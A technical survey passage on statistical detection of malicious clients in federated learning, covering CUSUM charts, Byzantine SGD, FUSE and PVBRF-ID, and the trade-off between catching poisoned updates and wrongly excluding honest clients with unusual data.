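Factories have long monitored production with control charts, which raise an alarm when a running statistic passes a limit. Engineers judge a chart by its in-control average run length, the expected number of rounds before the first false alarm when nothing is wrong. If an honest client has a 0.001 chance of a false alarm in each round, independently of earlier rounds, its average run length is $1/0.001 = 1{,}000$ rounds. With 100 independent clients, the first false alarm about any of them comes after only

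$$\frac{1}{1 - 0.999^{100}} \approx 10.5$$

rounds on average. An operator therefore needs to know whether a published run length refers to one client or to the whole system.

A long average run length is not a lifetime guarantee. A rule that bans half of all honest clients in round 1 and the other half in round 1,999 also has an average run length of 1,000. Even with a constant chance of a false alarm per round, many alarms come well before the average:

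| Average run length of the system | False alarm within 100 rounds | False alarm within 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 39% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 5% |

The usual chart for small, lasting changes is the CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. If $Z_t$ is a client's score in round $t$, with mean 0 when all is well, the server computes

$$S_t = \max(0,\ S_{t-1} + Z_t - d)$$

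and raises an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds a limit $H$. The constant $d$ pulls the sum down in ordinary rounds. As with the penalty in DROP, the floor at zero stops a client from building up credit. However, every return to zero gives an honest client a fresh chance of drifting up to $H$, so a false alarm is certain in an endless run.

### FedRR

Xie, Xian and colleagues brought this chart to federated learning in *Adversarial Client Detection via Non-parametric Subspace Monitoring* (2023). Their method, FedRR, starts with a period without attacks, which lasted 50 rounds in their experiments. The server collects the updates from this period and finds the few directions that account for most of their variation. In later rounds, it computes the part of each update that lies outside those directions and ranks the $K$ clients by the length of this residual.

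Ranks solve the problem of the unknown distribution. If all clients' data come from one distribution, every order of the clients is equally likely, whatever the residuals look like. The server converts a client's rank $r$ into a standard normal score,

$$Z = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{r - U}{K}\right),$$

where $U$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and feeds it into the client's CUSUM. The order is also independent from round to round, because the server's average treats all clients alike and the next model contains no information about who ranked where. The operator can therefore find $H$ before training by simulating random orders. A badly chosen set of directions makes attacks harder to detect but does not cause more false alarms. Per client, the server stores one number, the current sum.

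The experiments used MNIST, five clients, one attacker and a target run length of 30 rounds. An alarm about any client ends a run, so each honest client could expect to be falsely accused about once in 150 rounds. Over 500 rounds, the server would raise about 17 false alarms. Xie and colleagues chose the low target because training takes a long time. They report run lengths measured under attack but none measured without an attack. The paper prints the CUSUM with $d/2$ in place of $d$. By a standard approximation, the paper's limits give a run length near 30 with $d$ but roughly half that with $d/2$.

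FedRR detected changed labels, noisy images and noise added to the model after 4.1 to 5.1 rounds on average. An attacker that ranks highest in every round has an average $Z$ of 1.40. With $d = 0.5$ and $H = 3.28$, its sum should pass the limit after about 4.3 rounds, which matches the experimental result for noise added to the model. A larger attack would not have been easier to detect, because the highest rank gives the same $Z$ however large the attack is. When the server ranked clients by the length of the whole update instead of the residual, the same attack took about 22 rounds to detect, not much less than the 30 rounds expected without an attack.

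A much stricter limit on false alarms would delay detection only a little. Keeping the chance of any false alarm at 5% over 500 rounds requires an average run length of about 9,750, which raises $H$ from 3.28 to about 9. The detector then takes about 11 rounds, instead of four, to catch the attacker that always ranks highest.

The calculation requires clients to be interchangeable, which Xie and colleagues call a major limitation. The server accuses an honest client that always ranks highest as quickly as it accuses an attacker. The paper's proof also treats each round's data as a fresh sample, but clients usually reuse the same examples across rounds. A client whose examples happen to produce large residuals may therefore rank high in many rounds, even if all clients drew their data from one distribution.

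### Byzantine SGD

Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li (2018), in *Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent*, controlled false exclusions over the whole run. In their setting, every client computes one gradient at the current model in each round. The server keeps two running sums for each client:

$$B_{k,t} = \sum_{s=1}^{t} g_{k,s}, \qquad A_{k,t} = \sum_{s=1}^{t} \langle g_{k,s},\, w_s - w_1\rangle .$$

The vector $B_{k,t}$ shows where the client has pushed the model in total, and the number $A_{k,t}$ measures how far the client has pushed along the path the model has taken. The server compares each client's two sums and current gradient with the corresponding medians across clients. For vectors, the median is any client's vector that lies close to more than half of the others. The server permanently excludes a client that strays too far from the median on any of the three measures.

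The limits follow from how far an honest client's sum can drift. Suppose there is one parameter, and an honest client's gradient differs from the true gradient by a random error of at most $V$, with mean zero whatever has happened before. The sum of these errors is a martingale, a process with no tendency to rise or fall. For $m$ honest clients and $T$ rounds, the Azuma-Hoeffding inequality gives

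$$P\big(\text{any client's sum of errors ever exceeds } r\big) \le 2m\,e^{-r^2/(2TV^2)} .$$

Like Ville's inequality, this covers all rounds at once. With $m = 100$, $T = 500$ and $V = 1$, the right side is 5% when $r = 91$. If all honest sums stay within 91 of the true sum and honest clients are the majority, the median is also within 91 of the true sum, so no honest client is more than 182 from the median. With a limit of 182, the server keeps every honest client in training for all 500 rounds with probability at least 95%.

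This limit is cautious. If the errors are spread evenly between −1 and 1, an honest client's sum typically drifts by only about 13 in 500 rounds, so false exclusions should be far rarer than 5%. However, such a high limit also slows detection. A malicious client that shifts its gradient by 4 in every round is excluded after about 46 rounds, and one that shifts it by 1 is excluded after about 180. A client that shifts it by 0.3 usually remains for the whole run.

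The harm from survivors is also limited. The limit grows with $\sqrt T$, so the average pull of an undetected attacker shrinks with $1/\sqrt T$ as the planned run gets longer. For convex problems, Alistarh and colleagues proved that the method comes within $\epsilon$ of the best loss after a number of rounds proportional, up to logarithms, to

$$\frac{1}{m\epsilon^2} + \frac{\alpha^2}{\epsilon^2},$$

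where $\alpha < 1/2$ is the malicious share. Without malicious clients, the second term disappears and the count is that of ordinary training.

The guarantee requires all honest clients to have the same expected gradient. If one hospital's gradient differs from the true one by 0.5 on average, the differences add up to 182, the limit for a 500-round run, after about 364 rounds, and the server excludes it. Longer runs tolerate smaller differences, because the sum grows in proportion to the number of rounds and the limit grows only with its square root. A hospital's expected sum reaches the limit at a difference of about 0.36 per round over 500 rounds, but at only about 0.12 over 5,000. The server also needs to know $V$, which has no obvious value for neural networks. The guarantee fails if $V$ is set too low, and attackers stay longer if it is set too high.

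*Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Allen-Zhu, Ebrahimian, Li and Alistarh, 2020) extended the method to non-convex problems, which include training neural networks. Its version, SafeguardSGD, drops $A_{k,t}$ and sums each client's gradients over a short and a long window. The sums reset to zero at the start of each window, but the server still removes clients permanently. The server also adds small random noise to each step, which helps the model leave points where the gradient is zero but the loss is not at a minimum.

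A short window catches sudden attacks sooner. In the example, suppose the server splits its 5% allowance equally between one window of 500 rounds and ten windows of 50. The limits are about 190 for the long window and 67 for each short one. A client that begins shifting its gradient by 4 at the start of a short window is caught after about 17 rounds instead of 46. A shift of 1 adds up to only 50 in a short window, so the server still needs the long window to catch it.

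### Detecting an attack without naming the attacker

Bonnerjee, Karmakar and Wu (2026), in *Sharp Gaussian approximations for Decentralized Federated Learning*, test whether the training process as a whole changed at some point. In their setting there is no central server. Clients train locally and mix their models with those of their neighbours every few steps. Let $Y_t$ be the average of all clients' models after step $t$ and $\bar Y_t$ the average of $Y_1, \dots, Y_t$. The test statistic is

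$$R_t = \max_{1 \le s \le t} s\,\lvert \bar Y_s - \bar Y_t \rvert .$$

The test statistic becomes large if the models before some step $s$ differ, on average, from those up to step $t$. The test uses no record of individual clients, so it can't identify the attacker. It could trigger tests of individual clients, such as the cross-round check in CustodianFL, which has no known false alarm rate.

The distribution of $R_t$ without an attack is intractable, so they approximate it by simulation, a method called a bootstrap. They prove that the sum of the models' deviations from the optimum stays close, at all steps at once, to the same sum for a simpler process:

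$$Y_t^G = (I - \eta_t A)\,Y_{t-1}^G + \frac{\eta_t}{\sqrt K} Z_t .$$

Here $\eta_t$ is the step size, $A$ describes the curvature of the loss at the optimum, $K$ is the number of clients and $Z_t$ is normal noise with a suitable covariance. An operator can simulate many such attack-free runs to see how large $R_t$ gets by chance. A second version simulates each client separately, which needs less information sharing but gives a slightly worse approximation. In experiments with 500 steps and 10 to 50 clients, both versions matched the real process better than did the Brownian motion used in standard theory.

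The method allows honest clients to have different data because it compares the average model only with its own past. It may therefore miss an attack that is present from the first step, and it can raise a false alarm when honest clients' data changes.

The false alarm guarantee has a gap as printed. Bonnerjee and colleagues compare $R_t$ at each step with, say, the 95% quantile of the simulated $R_t$ for that step, and state that the chance of ever exceeding these quantiles tends to at most 5%. But a separate quantile for each step limits the error only at that step. Because the approximation covers all steps, the operator can close the gap by choosing one boundary that 95% of the simulated runs never cross.

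Detection can be slow. In a simplified case with one parameter and independent noise of standard deviation 1 per step, the 5% limit for a single step $t$ is about $1.36\sqrt t$. If an attack shifts the parameter by 0.5 from step 250, its effect on $R_t$, ignoring noise, passes the limit after about 60 steps. The same attack from step 50 needs about 90 steps and barely passes, because there are few clean steps for comparison. A boundary valid for the whole run would be higher, and the early attack might never cross it.

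The theory assumes a strongly convex loss, which rules out most neural networks. The simulation also needs the curvature matrix and the noise covariance, each with $d^2$ entries for a model with $d$ parameters. These matrices are manageable for a regression with 50 coefficients, but each would have a trillion entries for a network with a million parameters.

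## Honest clients with unusual data

Most tests described so far check whether a client's update looks like a draw from the same distribution as the others. An honest hospital with unusual patients may produce updates that do come from a different distribution. *Fairis* (2026) states that distance-based defences share the assumption that malicious updates are statistical outliers. A server that rejects outliers also has to assume that honest updates are not outliers, and this assumption fails when clients' data are heterogeneous. Heterogeneity also helps attackers because, according to *ProDiGy* (2025), differences between honest clients' gradients make malicious updates harder to tell from honest ones.

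### More rounds make it worse

Suppose client $k$'s standardised score in round $t$ is

$$z_{k,t} = \delta_k + \varepsilon_{k,t},$$

where the noise $\varepsilon_{k,t}$ is independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and $\delta_k$ is a lasting offset that comes from the client's data. The usual null hypothesis is $\delta_k = 0$. If it is false, the running total $Z_t$ has mean $\delta_k\sqrt t$. For an honest client with an offset of 0.2, this reaches $0.2\sqrt{625} = 5$ after 625 rounds.

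In any single round the offset has little effect, raising the three-sigma rule's chance of rejecting this client from 0.13% to 0.26%. Over many rounds, however, no correction for repeated looks prevents its eventual rejection. With a lifetime error limit of 0.0005, the confidence sequence described earlier puts the limit on $Z_t$ at about 4.6 by round 540, when the client's average $Z_t$ passes it. Making the error limit a thousand times smaller delays this only until about round 900, because the client's average $Z_t$ grows in proportion to $\sqrt t$, far faster than the limit. The test correctly detects that the client's data differ, but that difference isn't evidence of malice.

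Calibration on clean runs doesn't fix this. Suppose the honest clients' offsets are normally distributed and account for only 4% of the variance in a round's scores. A threshold at the 99th percentile of clean scores then rejects 1% of honest updates per round on average, as intended. But a typical offset is 0.2 standard deviations of the score, and it adds up over rounds. At round 625, about 36% of honest clients have running totals beyond a limit that only 0.05% should exceed.

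### Typical and atypical sites in PVBRF-ID

Aljumaily, Allami and colleagues (2026), in *PVBRF-ID*, measured which honest clients lose their updates. Their system trains a detector of network attacks across oilfield sites, using two servers that test the updates cryptographically without seeing them. As in FLTrust, the servers also train on a small clean dataset to obtain a reference update $r_t$. They accept an update $x_k$ if

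$$\lVert x_k\rVert \le \kappa\,\lVert r_t\rVert \quad\text{and}\quad \cos(x_k, r_t) \ge \tau .$$

The experiments used public data on industrial network traffic with 15 classes, one for normal traffic and 14 for attacks. Ten simulated sites held very different mixes of these classes, with attacks making up between 14% and 95% of a site's traffic. Each setting ran for 30 rounds with ten random seeds. The table compares the third of sites whose class mix was closest to the clean dataset's with the third whose mix was farthest from it. The last two columns show macro-F1, a measure of detection accuracy from 0 to 1 that weights every class equally. For the last column, two of the ten sites sent their updates with the sign flipped and the length quadrupled.

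| Rule | Honest updates rejected | Accepted, typical third | Accepted, atypical third | Macro-F1, no attack | Macro-F1, flipped signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\kappa = 1.5$ | 43.5% | 82.4% | 33.7% | 0.688 | 0.683 |
| $\kappa = 2.5$ | 9.2% | 95.8% | 86.0% | 0.703 | 0.693 |
| $\kappa = 3.5$ | 0.9% | 99.2% | 99.6% | 0.708 | 0.696 |
| $\kappa = 5.0$ | 0.8% | 99.2% | 99.7% | 0.708 | 0.696 |
| Multi-Krum | 30.0% | 93.5% | 40.7% | 0.690 | 0.686 |

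At the tightest bound, atypical sites lost two thirds of their updates and typical sites less than a fifth. This is probably because the shared model fits an atypical site's data poorly, so local training moves it farther and produces a longer update. Multi-Krum rejected 30% of updates in total because its quota was seven of the ten updates in every round. It rejected fewer honest updates than the tightest norm bound, but its rejections were spread even less equally across sites.

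Loosening the bound to 3.5 removed the inequality without worsening any result in these columns. Choosing such a bound in advance is difficult. Aljumaily and colleagues calibrated $\kappa$ on six attack-free rounds of one run, in which the longest honest update was 2.07 times as long as the reference. A bound of 2.5 is above that ratio, yet it rejected 9.2% of honest updates in the full experiment. Either the other runs had more extreme sites or the ratio rose later in training.

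Rejecting 43.5% of honest updates reduced detection accuracy surprisingly little. Macro-F1 fell by 0.02, and Multi-Krum's deficit of 0.018 has a margin of error of 0.019. Aljumaily and colleagues write that Multi-Krum excludes the sites with rare attack classes, "whose data the federation most needs". That may be true, but macro-F1 barely fell even though it counts rare classes as heavily as common ones, and their results for individual attack classes don't include Multi-Krum.

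The direction test involves a sharper trade-off. With $\tau = 0$, the servers rejected 16.5% of honest updates in attack-free runs, and about a third of those sent late in training. The table uses $\tau = -0.3$, which accepts updates that point somewhat away from the reference and lowers the total to 0.9%, but an attacker can use the same allowance. Aljumaily and colleagues tested an attacker that knew both limits and sent harmful updates just inside them, and the servers never rejected it. When it controlled three of the ten sites, macro-F1 was 0.571 at $\tau = -0.3$ and 0.640 at $\tau = 0$. Ordinary backdoor updates also passed because they are short and point in nearly the right direction, and the backdoors had a 100% success rate.

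### Fairness weighting and trusted class directions

Some federated systems enlarge unusual updates on purpose. In $q$-fair learning, which tries to prevent a model from working well for most clients and badly for a few, each client multiplies its ordinary update $x_k$ by a power of its own loss $F_k$:

$$u_k = F_k^{\,q}\, x_k .$$

With $q = 1$, a client whose loss is three times as high gets three times the weight. The server receives only the product $u_k$, so it can't use the length of $u_k$ to distinguish a client with a high loss from one that inflated its update to do damage. A length test therefore tends to reject the high-loss clients that the weighting is meant to help.

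Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, replace the single standard of comparison with one direction per class. The server holds 20 trusted, labelled examples of each class and computes the update $g_c$ that class $c$ alone would produce. If honest clients differ only in their mix of classes, each honest update is approximately a weighted sum of these directions. Fairness weighting multiplies all the weights by the same number, so none of them becomes negative. The server finds the best fit with nonnegative weights and calculates two scores:

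$$\hat a = \arg\min_{a \ge 0} \Big\lVert u_k - \sum_c a_c g_c \Big\rVert^2, \qquad L_k = \sum_c \hat a_c, \qquad D_k = \frac{\lVert u_k - \sum_c \hat a_c g_c\rVert^2}{\lVert u_k\rVert^2}.$$

With $q = 1$, a client with 80% cat pictures, 20% dog pictures and a loss of 1.5 has weights of 1.2 and 0.3, so $L_k = 1.5$ and $D_k = 0$. A client with the opposite mix fits just as well, even if its update is far from the first client's. If the first client flips the sign of its update and the two class directions are perpendicular, the best allowed fit is zero and $D_k = 1$.

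The server rejects $f$ updates per round. It first rejects those whose $L_k$ is more than 2.5 times the median, then those with the highest $D_k$ until it reaches $f$.

In the main experiments, Sun and colleagues compared FUSE with H-nobs, an earlier method that rejects the longest updates. Each round had ten honest and four malicious updates, and the server knew how many were malicious. The table covers the first 300 rounds, averaged over seven attacks and five random seeds. "High-loss" means the 20% of honest updates that came from the clients with the highest losses.

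| Data | High-loss honest updates rejected, H-nobs | High-loss honest updates rejected, FUSE | Malicious updates rejected, H-nobs | Malicious updates rejected, FUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 35.0% | 0.2% | 63.3% | 98.7% |
| MNIST | 35.7% | 1.7% | 61.1% | 96.1% |
| EMNIST (letters and digits) | 24.0% | 0.0% | 66.1% | 99.8% |
| AGNews (news articles) | 22.2% | 9.7% | 68.6% | 85.7% |

The averages don't show that, on AGNews, the server caught every malicious update in six of the attacks but none in the seventh, ALIE, in which attackers keep their updates within the honest clients' normal spread. Under ALIE, the server also rejected 68% of the high-loss honest updates.

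Because the server rejects a fixed quota of four updates, it rejects one honest update for every malicious one it misses. Over 1,000 rounds on MNIST, FUSE caught only 58% of updates with flipped signs and rejected 17% of honest ones. For five of the other attacks, it caught at least 94% of malicious updates and rejected at most 2% of honest ones. FUSE probably misses flipped updates because the class directions nearly cancel one another as the model approaches an optimum, so a flipped mixture of them can also be a valid mixture.

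If nobody attacks and the quota stays at four, the server rejects 40% of honest updates, and the high-loss clients keep only 53% to 79% of their intended weight. Sun and colleagues also tried a threshold of the median plus three median absolute deviations, which needs no quota. This threshold cut false rejections to between 2.8% and 5.7% when nobody attacked, but it also lowered the share of malicious updates caught from 88–97% to 71–79%.

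The geometry is exact only for very small training steps. In a test on MNIST, clients took one, two or five local steps per round, and the server computed its class directions with the same number. The median share of an honest update that the class directions couldn't explain was 0.14 with one step, 0.25 with two and 0.36 with five. Averaged over the attacks, the server caught 88%, 81% and 79% of malicious updates and rejected 5%, 8% and 8% of honest ones. Even five steps is few compared with PVBRF-ID, where the sites took 30 smaller steps per round.

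FUSE also assumes that a class looks alike at every client, which is false if one hospital uses a different scanner. Sun and colleagues simulated such differences by rotating, recolouring or corrupting some clients' images. The server rejected only 1.4% to 2.0% of honest updates, although these runs lasted just 300 rounds.

Screening updates against trusted class directions lets through any harmful update that is a plausible mixture of classes. An attacker that constructed such updates lowered final accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.4% to 65.6%. On the image tasks, the server screened only the final, classifying part of the network. When attackers sent honest updates for that part and reversed the updates for the rest, training collapsed on all three image datasets.

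### A tolerance in the null hypothesis

A more direct repair is to change the hypothesis from $\delta_k = 0$ to $\delta_k \le \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the largest offset the server is willing to attribute to honest differences. For independent normal scores with variance 1, a suitable e-process is

$$E_t = \exp\!\Big(\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{t}(z_{k,i} - \Delta) - \tfrac12\lambda^2 t\Big), \qquad \lambda > 0 .$$

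Each round multiplies the evidence by a factor with expectation $e^{\lambda(\delta_k - \Delta)}$, which is at most 1 if the offset is within the tolerance. By Ville's inequality, the bound on false rejection then holds for such a client over the whole run, however long it lasts, but detection is slower. The table gives the approximate number of rounds until the evidence reaches 2,000 if the server uses the best $\lambda$ for each offset.

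| Client's offset | No tolerance | $\Delta = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 15 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 61 | 169 |
| 0.3 | 169 | 1,520 |
| 0.2 | 380 | usually never |

A tolerance barely delays detection of strong attacks, but it lets a patient attacker keep making small shifts indefinitely. Suppose the scores measure position along one direction, and 20 of 100 clients each shift their updates by 0.2 in that direction. The average of all clients then moves by 0.04 per round, which adds up to 25 over 625 rounds. The honest noise in the average adds up to only about 2.5, because it partly cancels across rounds.

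The operator also has to choose $\Delta$ without knowing which clients are honest. The bounds $\kappa$ and $\tau$ in PVBRF-ID are tolerances of this kind. Six clean rounds were too few to tell a safe $\kappa$ from an unsafe one.

### Other standards of comparison

A server can cancel out a lasting offset by comparing each client with its own past, as FLDetector does. But the server has to estimate the client's baseline, and an average over 50 rounds has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{50} \approx 0.14$. If the server treats that average as exact, the error becomes a new offset, and an honest client with an error of that size reaches a standardized total of 5 after about 1,250 rounds. If the server allows for the error, the expected z-score for a later shift of 0.5 cannot exceed $0.5\sqrt{50} \approx 3.5$, however long the server waits.

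This comparison misses a client that has been malicious since the first round, because its baseline also comes from malicious updates. Updating the baseline lets a malicious client avoid detection by changing its updates gradually, but keeping it fixed causes false alarms when an honest client's data change.

Comparison within clusters protects honest minorities by judging similar clients against one another. In the earlier example of 20 hospitals, the four that send 1 would form their own group and none of them would stand out. But every cluster needs its own honest majority. If five malicious clients join and imitate those four hospitals, they control the cluster, although they are only a fifth of all clients. Colluding attackers can also send nearly identical updates and form a cluster in which nobody is an outlier. If the server rejects whole clusters for being different, it will again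 reject the honest minority.

In bucketing, the server shuffles the clients each round, averages their updates in groups of size $s$ and tests the averages. Averaging divides a client's offset by $s$ but the noise by only $\sqrt s$, so in standard deviations the offset falls from $\delta_k$ to $\delta_k/\sqrt s$. With groups of four, an offset of 0.2 becomes 0.1, and an honest client's total takes 2,500 rounds to reach 5 instead of 625. Bucketing therefore delays the false rejection but doesn't prevent it. Malicious shifts shrink by the same factor, so weak attacks pass more easily. A strong attacker spoils its whole group, so with 20 clients in five groups, three attackers in different groups are enough to corrupt a majority of the groups, and each group the server rejects may include three honest clients.

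Otmani, El-Azouzi and Labatut (2025), in *FedSV*, use groups to measure what a client contributes instead of how similar it is. Their score is the Shapley value from game theory. Let $v(S)$ be the accuracy, on the server's test data, of the combined model of a group $S$. If $N$ clients join one at a time in the order $\pi$, and $S_{\pi,k}$ contains those who join before client $k$, the score is

$$\mathrm{SV}_k = \frac{1}{N!}\sum_{\pi}\big[v(S_{\pi,k}\cup\{k\}) - v(S_{\pi,k})\big].$$

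A client with digits that the others lack can greatly raise accuracy, even if its update is far from theirs. Since 20 clients can join in about $2.4\times10^{18}$ orders, the server estimates each client's average effect on accuracy from a sample of orders. In experiments on MNIST, each of 20 clients held only three of the ten digits. Accuracy stayed close to that of a run without malicious clients even when half the clients flipped the signs of their updates.

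Like other tests based on accuracy, this one should miss most backdoors. Otmani and colleagues report similar results for backdoors but give no figures. False rejections are also likely when no client is attacking. The server groups the scores into one or two clusters and, if there are two, drops the clients in the lower one. In the experiments, the penalty for a second cluster was zero, so the server always formed two clusters and dropped at least one client.

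### Keeping or dropping atypical clients

Researchers disagree about whether a server should keep atypical clients for fairness or accept losing them for accuracy. *Privacy, Robustness, and Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Intrusion Detection* (2026) argues for aggregation rules that can distinguish minority gradients from malicious ones. It reports that fairness collapsed under the coordinate-wise median even though all clients' data came from one distribution. It also makes the plausible prediction, which it does not test, that the collapse would be worse with realistic differences between clients.

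The clearest case for keeping atypical clients comes from Otmani and colleagues' experiments with Multi-Krum, where excluding them reduced both fairness and accuracy. When the number of attackers was unknown and the server was set to assume 50%, accuracy was lower with 20% malicious clients than with 40%. In the 20% case, the malicious clients happened to hold half of all examples of the digits 0, 1 and 2. The server never selected the honest clients that held the rest, because their updates were too far from the others, so the model received nothing useful about those three digits.

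Real hospitals may be in a similar position. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026) examines natural hospital splits instead of simulated clients and finds that distance-based rules need a minimum number of honest neighbours. An unusual hospital in a small consortium may have none. The paper also separates the damage a large hospital does when it turns malicious from the loss of its honest data. A server that wrongly bans a large honest hospital loses that hospital's data even without an attack.

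The case for dropping honest clients with unusual data is that accuracy often falls very little. When FUSE rejected 40% of honest updates on MNIST without an attack, accuracy fell only from 93.95% to 93.89% overall, and from 89.26% to 89.18% for the worst-served tenth of clients. Accuracy rose by 0.9 points on EMNIST and fell by 2.6 on CIFAR-10. Strict selection can also help under attack. With three of ten sites malicious, Multi-Krum reached a macro-F1 of 0.693, compared with 0.571 for PVBRF-ID. However, the comparison favours Multi-Krum because Aljumaily and colleagues designed the attack to exploit PVBRF-ID's limits.

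These results are compatible. FUSE drew its honest updates from 100 clients whose classes overlapped, so the remaining clients could supply most of what the server discarded. In Otmani and colleagues' experiment, only a few clients held each digit. Before dropping atypical clients, an operator would therefore need to know whether other clients have similar data, which is hard to determine when the data are private.

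A server can also keep atypical clients but limit their influence. Aljumaily and colleagues did this by shortening any accepted update that was longer than the reference to the reference's length. Macro-F1 fell from 0.708 to 0.697 without an attack but rose from 0.571 to 0.641 under the tailored attack. The latter score matched that of the strict direction test, which rejected 16.5% of honest updates.

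## Testing while the model and its reference change

When a server rejects a client, the model changes, and so do the updates that every client sends next. Suppose the best value of one parameter is 0 for 16 hospitals and 1 for four others, and each hospital's update covers half the distance from the global model to its own best value. If the server averages all 20 updates, the model settles at 0.2, where the four hospitals send 0.4 and the others send −0.1. If the server rejects the four, the model settles at 0, where the four send 0.5 and the others send 0. The four now look more unusual, although their data haven't changed.

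### Re-testing rejected clients

A server that bans a client can no longer find out whether the ban was a mistake. Banks have the same problem with loans, because they learn whether an applicant would repay only if they lend the money. Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano (2020), in *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story*, proved that a learner that updates its model only on accepted cases may never correct a wrong rejection. In their example, a tenth of cases belong to a group that shares no features with the rest and whose true value lies just above the cutoff. Noise in the first sample can push the estimate for this group below the cutoff. The learner then rejects the whole group and sees no more of its outcomes, so the loss keeps growing with the number of rounds.

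The records of banned clients are also biased. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) proved in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* that sample averages come out too low when experimenters collect more data on whatever has done well so far. Suppose an honest client's contribution is worth +1 or −1 with equal probability. The server bans the client if the first result is −1 and otherwise tests it once more. The recorded average is −1 with probability 1/2, 0 with probability 1/4 and 1 with probability 1/4, so its expected value is −0.25, although the true mean is 0.

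Some federated defences nevertheless ban clients permanently. In *FedTrident* (2026), a defence for vehicles that classify road conditions, the server keeps a rating for each vehicle, much like the penalty in DROP, and blacklists the vehicle once its rating falls below a minimum. Under the printed formula, the rating can't fall below that minimum, so the ban presumably applies when the rating reaches it. In *AntiFLipper* (2025), the server excludes a client after a set number of rounds with low trust. The paper proves that persistent low trust leads to exclusion, but acknowledges that this doesn't show that every excluded client is malicious.

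Probation is less final than permanent exclusion. In *Trust-Based Incentive Mechanisms in Semi-Decentralized Federated Learning Systems* (2026), a client with a trust score between 0.25 and 0.40 may take part at most every second round, and a client below 0.25 sits out two rounds. A client on a fixed schedule can predict its next test, but re-testing at random times prevents this.

If the server re-tests each rejected client with probability $p$ per round, the average wait for the next test is $1/p$ rounds. If an honest client exceeded the limit by chance after 40 tests, further tests should bring its running total back within the limit, but 40 more tests take about 400 rounds when $p = 0.1$. Re-testing does little harm if the server scores the update without using it. Re-testing doesn't help honest clients whose data really are unusual.

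There is little evidence on how often to re-test. Jiang and colleagues note that randomly accepting some rejected cases, a method called "apple tasting", did worse at spam filtering than never exploring. Zhang, Sapra and colleagues (2020) presented FedFomo in *Personalized Federated Learning with First Order Model Optimization*. Each client combines the models of the peers that help it most, and the server sends a random model with probability $\varepsilon$ so that clients can discover useful peers. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent relation between $\varepsilon$ and accuracy.

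### Thirteen sites that judge one another

Xu and Leung (2026), in the preprint *Does the Trust Boundary Hold over Time?*, built a benchmark that tracks the feedback between decisions and models over 600 rounds. Each receiving site, rather than a central server, uses its own patients' data to decide which parts of the other sites' models to import. A false rejection therefore deprives one receiver of one part of one source's model, and the source can still contribute elsewhere.

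The benchmark has 13 semi-synthetic sites: seven Canadian majority sites, three Canadian minority sites and three U.S. sites. The patients' characteristics come from two public synthetic datasets, and a known formula generates their outcomes. For each minority group, one block of variables has the opposite effect on the outcome. These groups have only 30 training patients each, so they need information from the majority but can't safely use all of it. The model has six components, which gives $13 \times 12 \times 6 = 936$ triples of receiver, source and component.

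In each round, a receiver trains locally and then moves each component a fraction $\kappa = \tfrac12$ of the way towards the average of the sources it has admitted. If a component is 1.0 after training and the admitted sources have values 2.0 and 3.0, it moves to 1.75, halfway to their average of 2.5.

The benefit of importing source $u$ into a reference model $a$ is the reduction in the receiver's loss:

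$$\mathcal L_r(a) - \mathcal L_r\big(a + \kappa P_j(u-a)\big),$$

where $P_j$ keeps only component $j$. The loss here is log loss, which penalises a model for giving a low probability to what actually happened. Because the formula gives every patient's true outcome probability, Xu and Leung can compute the expected benefit exactly for every triple in every round. They call this calculation the oracle. It divides the benefit by the largest change in any patient's prediction on the log-odds scale, which puts it between −1 and 1. A triple counts as useful above 0.001 and as harmful below −0.001.

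The sites don't see the oracle. In the CS-Gate method, a receiver compares the loss on its validation patients with and without the import and builds a confidence sequence for the benefit. The receiver admits the component if the interval lies above zero, rejects it if the interval lies below zero, and otherwise abstains. It re-tests rejected triples with probability 0.1 per round. Each interval has an error level of $0.05/936 \approx 0.00005$, so the chance that any of the 936 ever misses its target is at most 5%. This correction makes the intervals roughly 1.7 times as wide as for a single triple.

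### A fixed or a current reference

The receiver needs a reference model to measure the benefit. It can use its own model as it stood after 20 warm-up rounds of local training, or its current model, which already contains earlier imports.

Regulators of medical software face a similar choice. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies rules that approve an update if it improves at least one measure of accuracy and loses no more than a set margin on the others. Suppose the margin is one point, and ten successive updates each gain a little on healthy patients but lose 0.9 points on sick ones. If the regulator compares each update with the current version, all ten can pass, and the software ends up nine points worse at finding disease. Comparing each update with the original version prevents this gradual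 decline, but the regulator can then approve an update much worse than the current version. In the paper's simulations, gradual decline was common under rules without an overall error guarantee. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) spreads one error budget over an unlimited sequence of such comparisons.

In federated learning, a current reference can lose the evidence for a source because the receiver has admitted it. Xu and Leung show this with the loss $\tfrac12\lVert\theta - w\rVert^2$. The receiver starts at 0 and imports a perfect source, $u = w$, in every round. After $t$ imports, the benefits of the next one by the fixed and the current reference are

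$$\Delta^{\text{fixed}} = \big(\kappa - \tfrac{\kappa^2}{2}\big)\lVert w\rVert^2, \qquad \Delta^{\text{current}}_t = \big(\kappa - \tfrac{\kappa^2}{2}\big)(1-\kappa)^{2t}\,\lVert w\rVert^2 .$$

With $w = 1$ and $\kappa = \tfrac12$, the benefit measured against the fixed reference stays at 0.375. The benefit measured against the current reference falls to a quarter of its previous value each round, from 0.375 to 0.094 and then 0.023. It falls because the receiver has already gained most of what it can from the source, which is as good as before.

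A fixed reference has the opposite weakness. Suppose the best value is still $w = 1$, but the source sends 2.5.

| Import | Receiver's model | Its loss | Benefit by fixed reference | Benefit by current reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.500 | | |
| first | 1.25 | 0.031 | +0.469 | +0.469 |
| second | 1.88 | 0.383 | +0.469 | −0.352 |
| third | 2.19 | 0.705 | +0.469 | −0.322 |
| in the long run | 2.50 | 1.125 | +0.469 | 0 |

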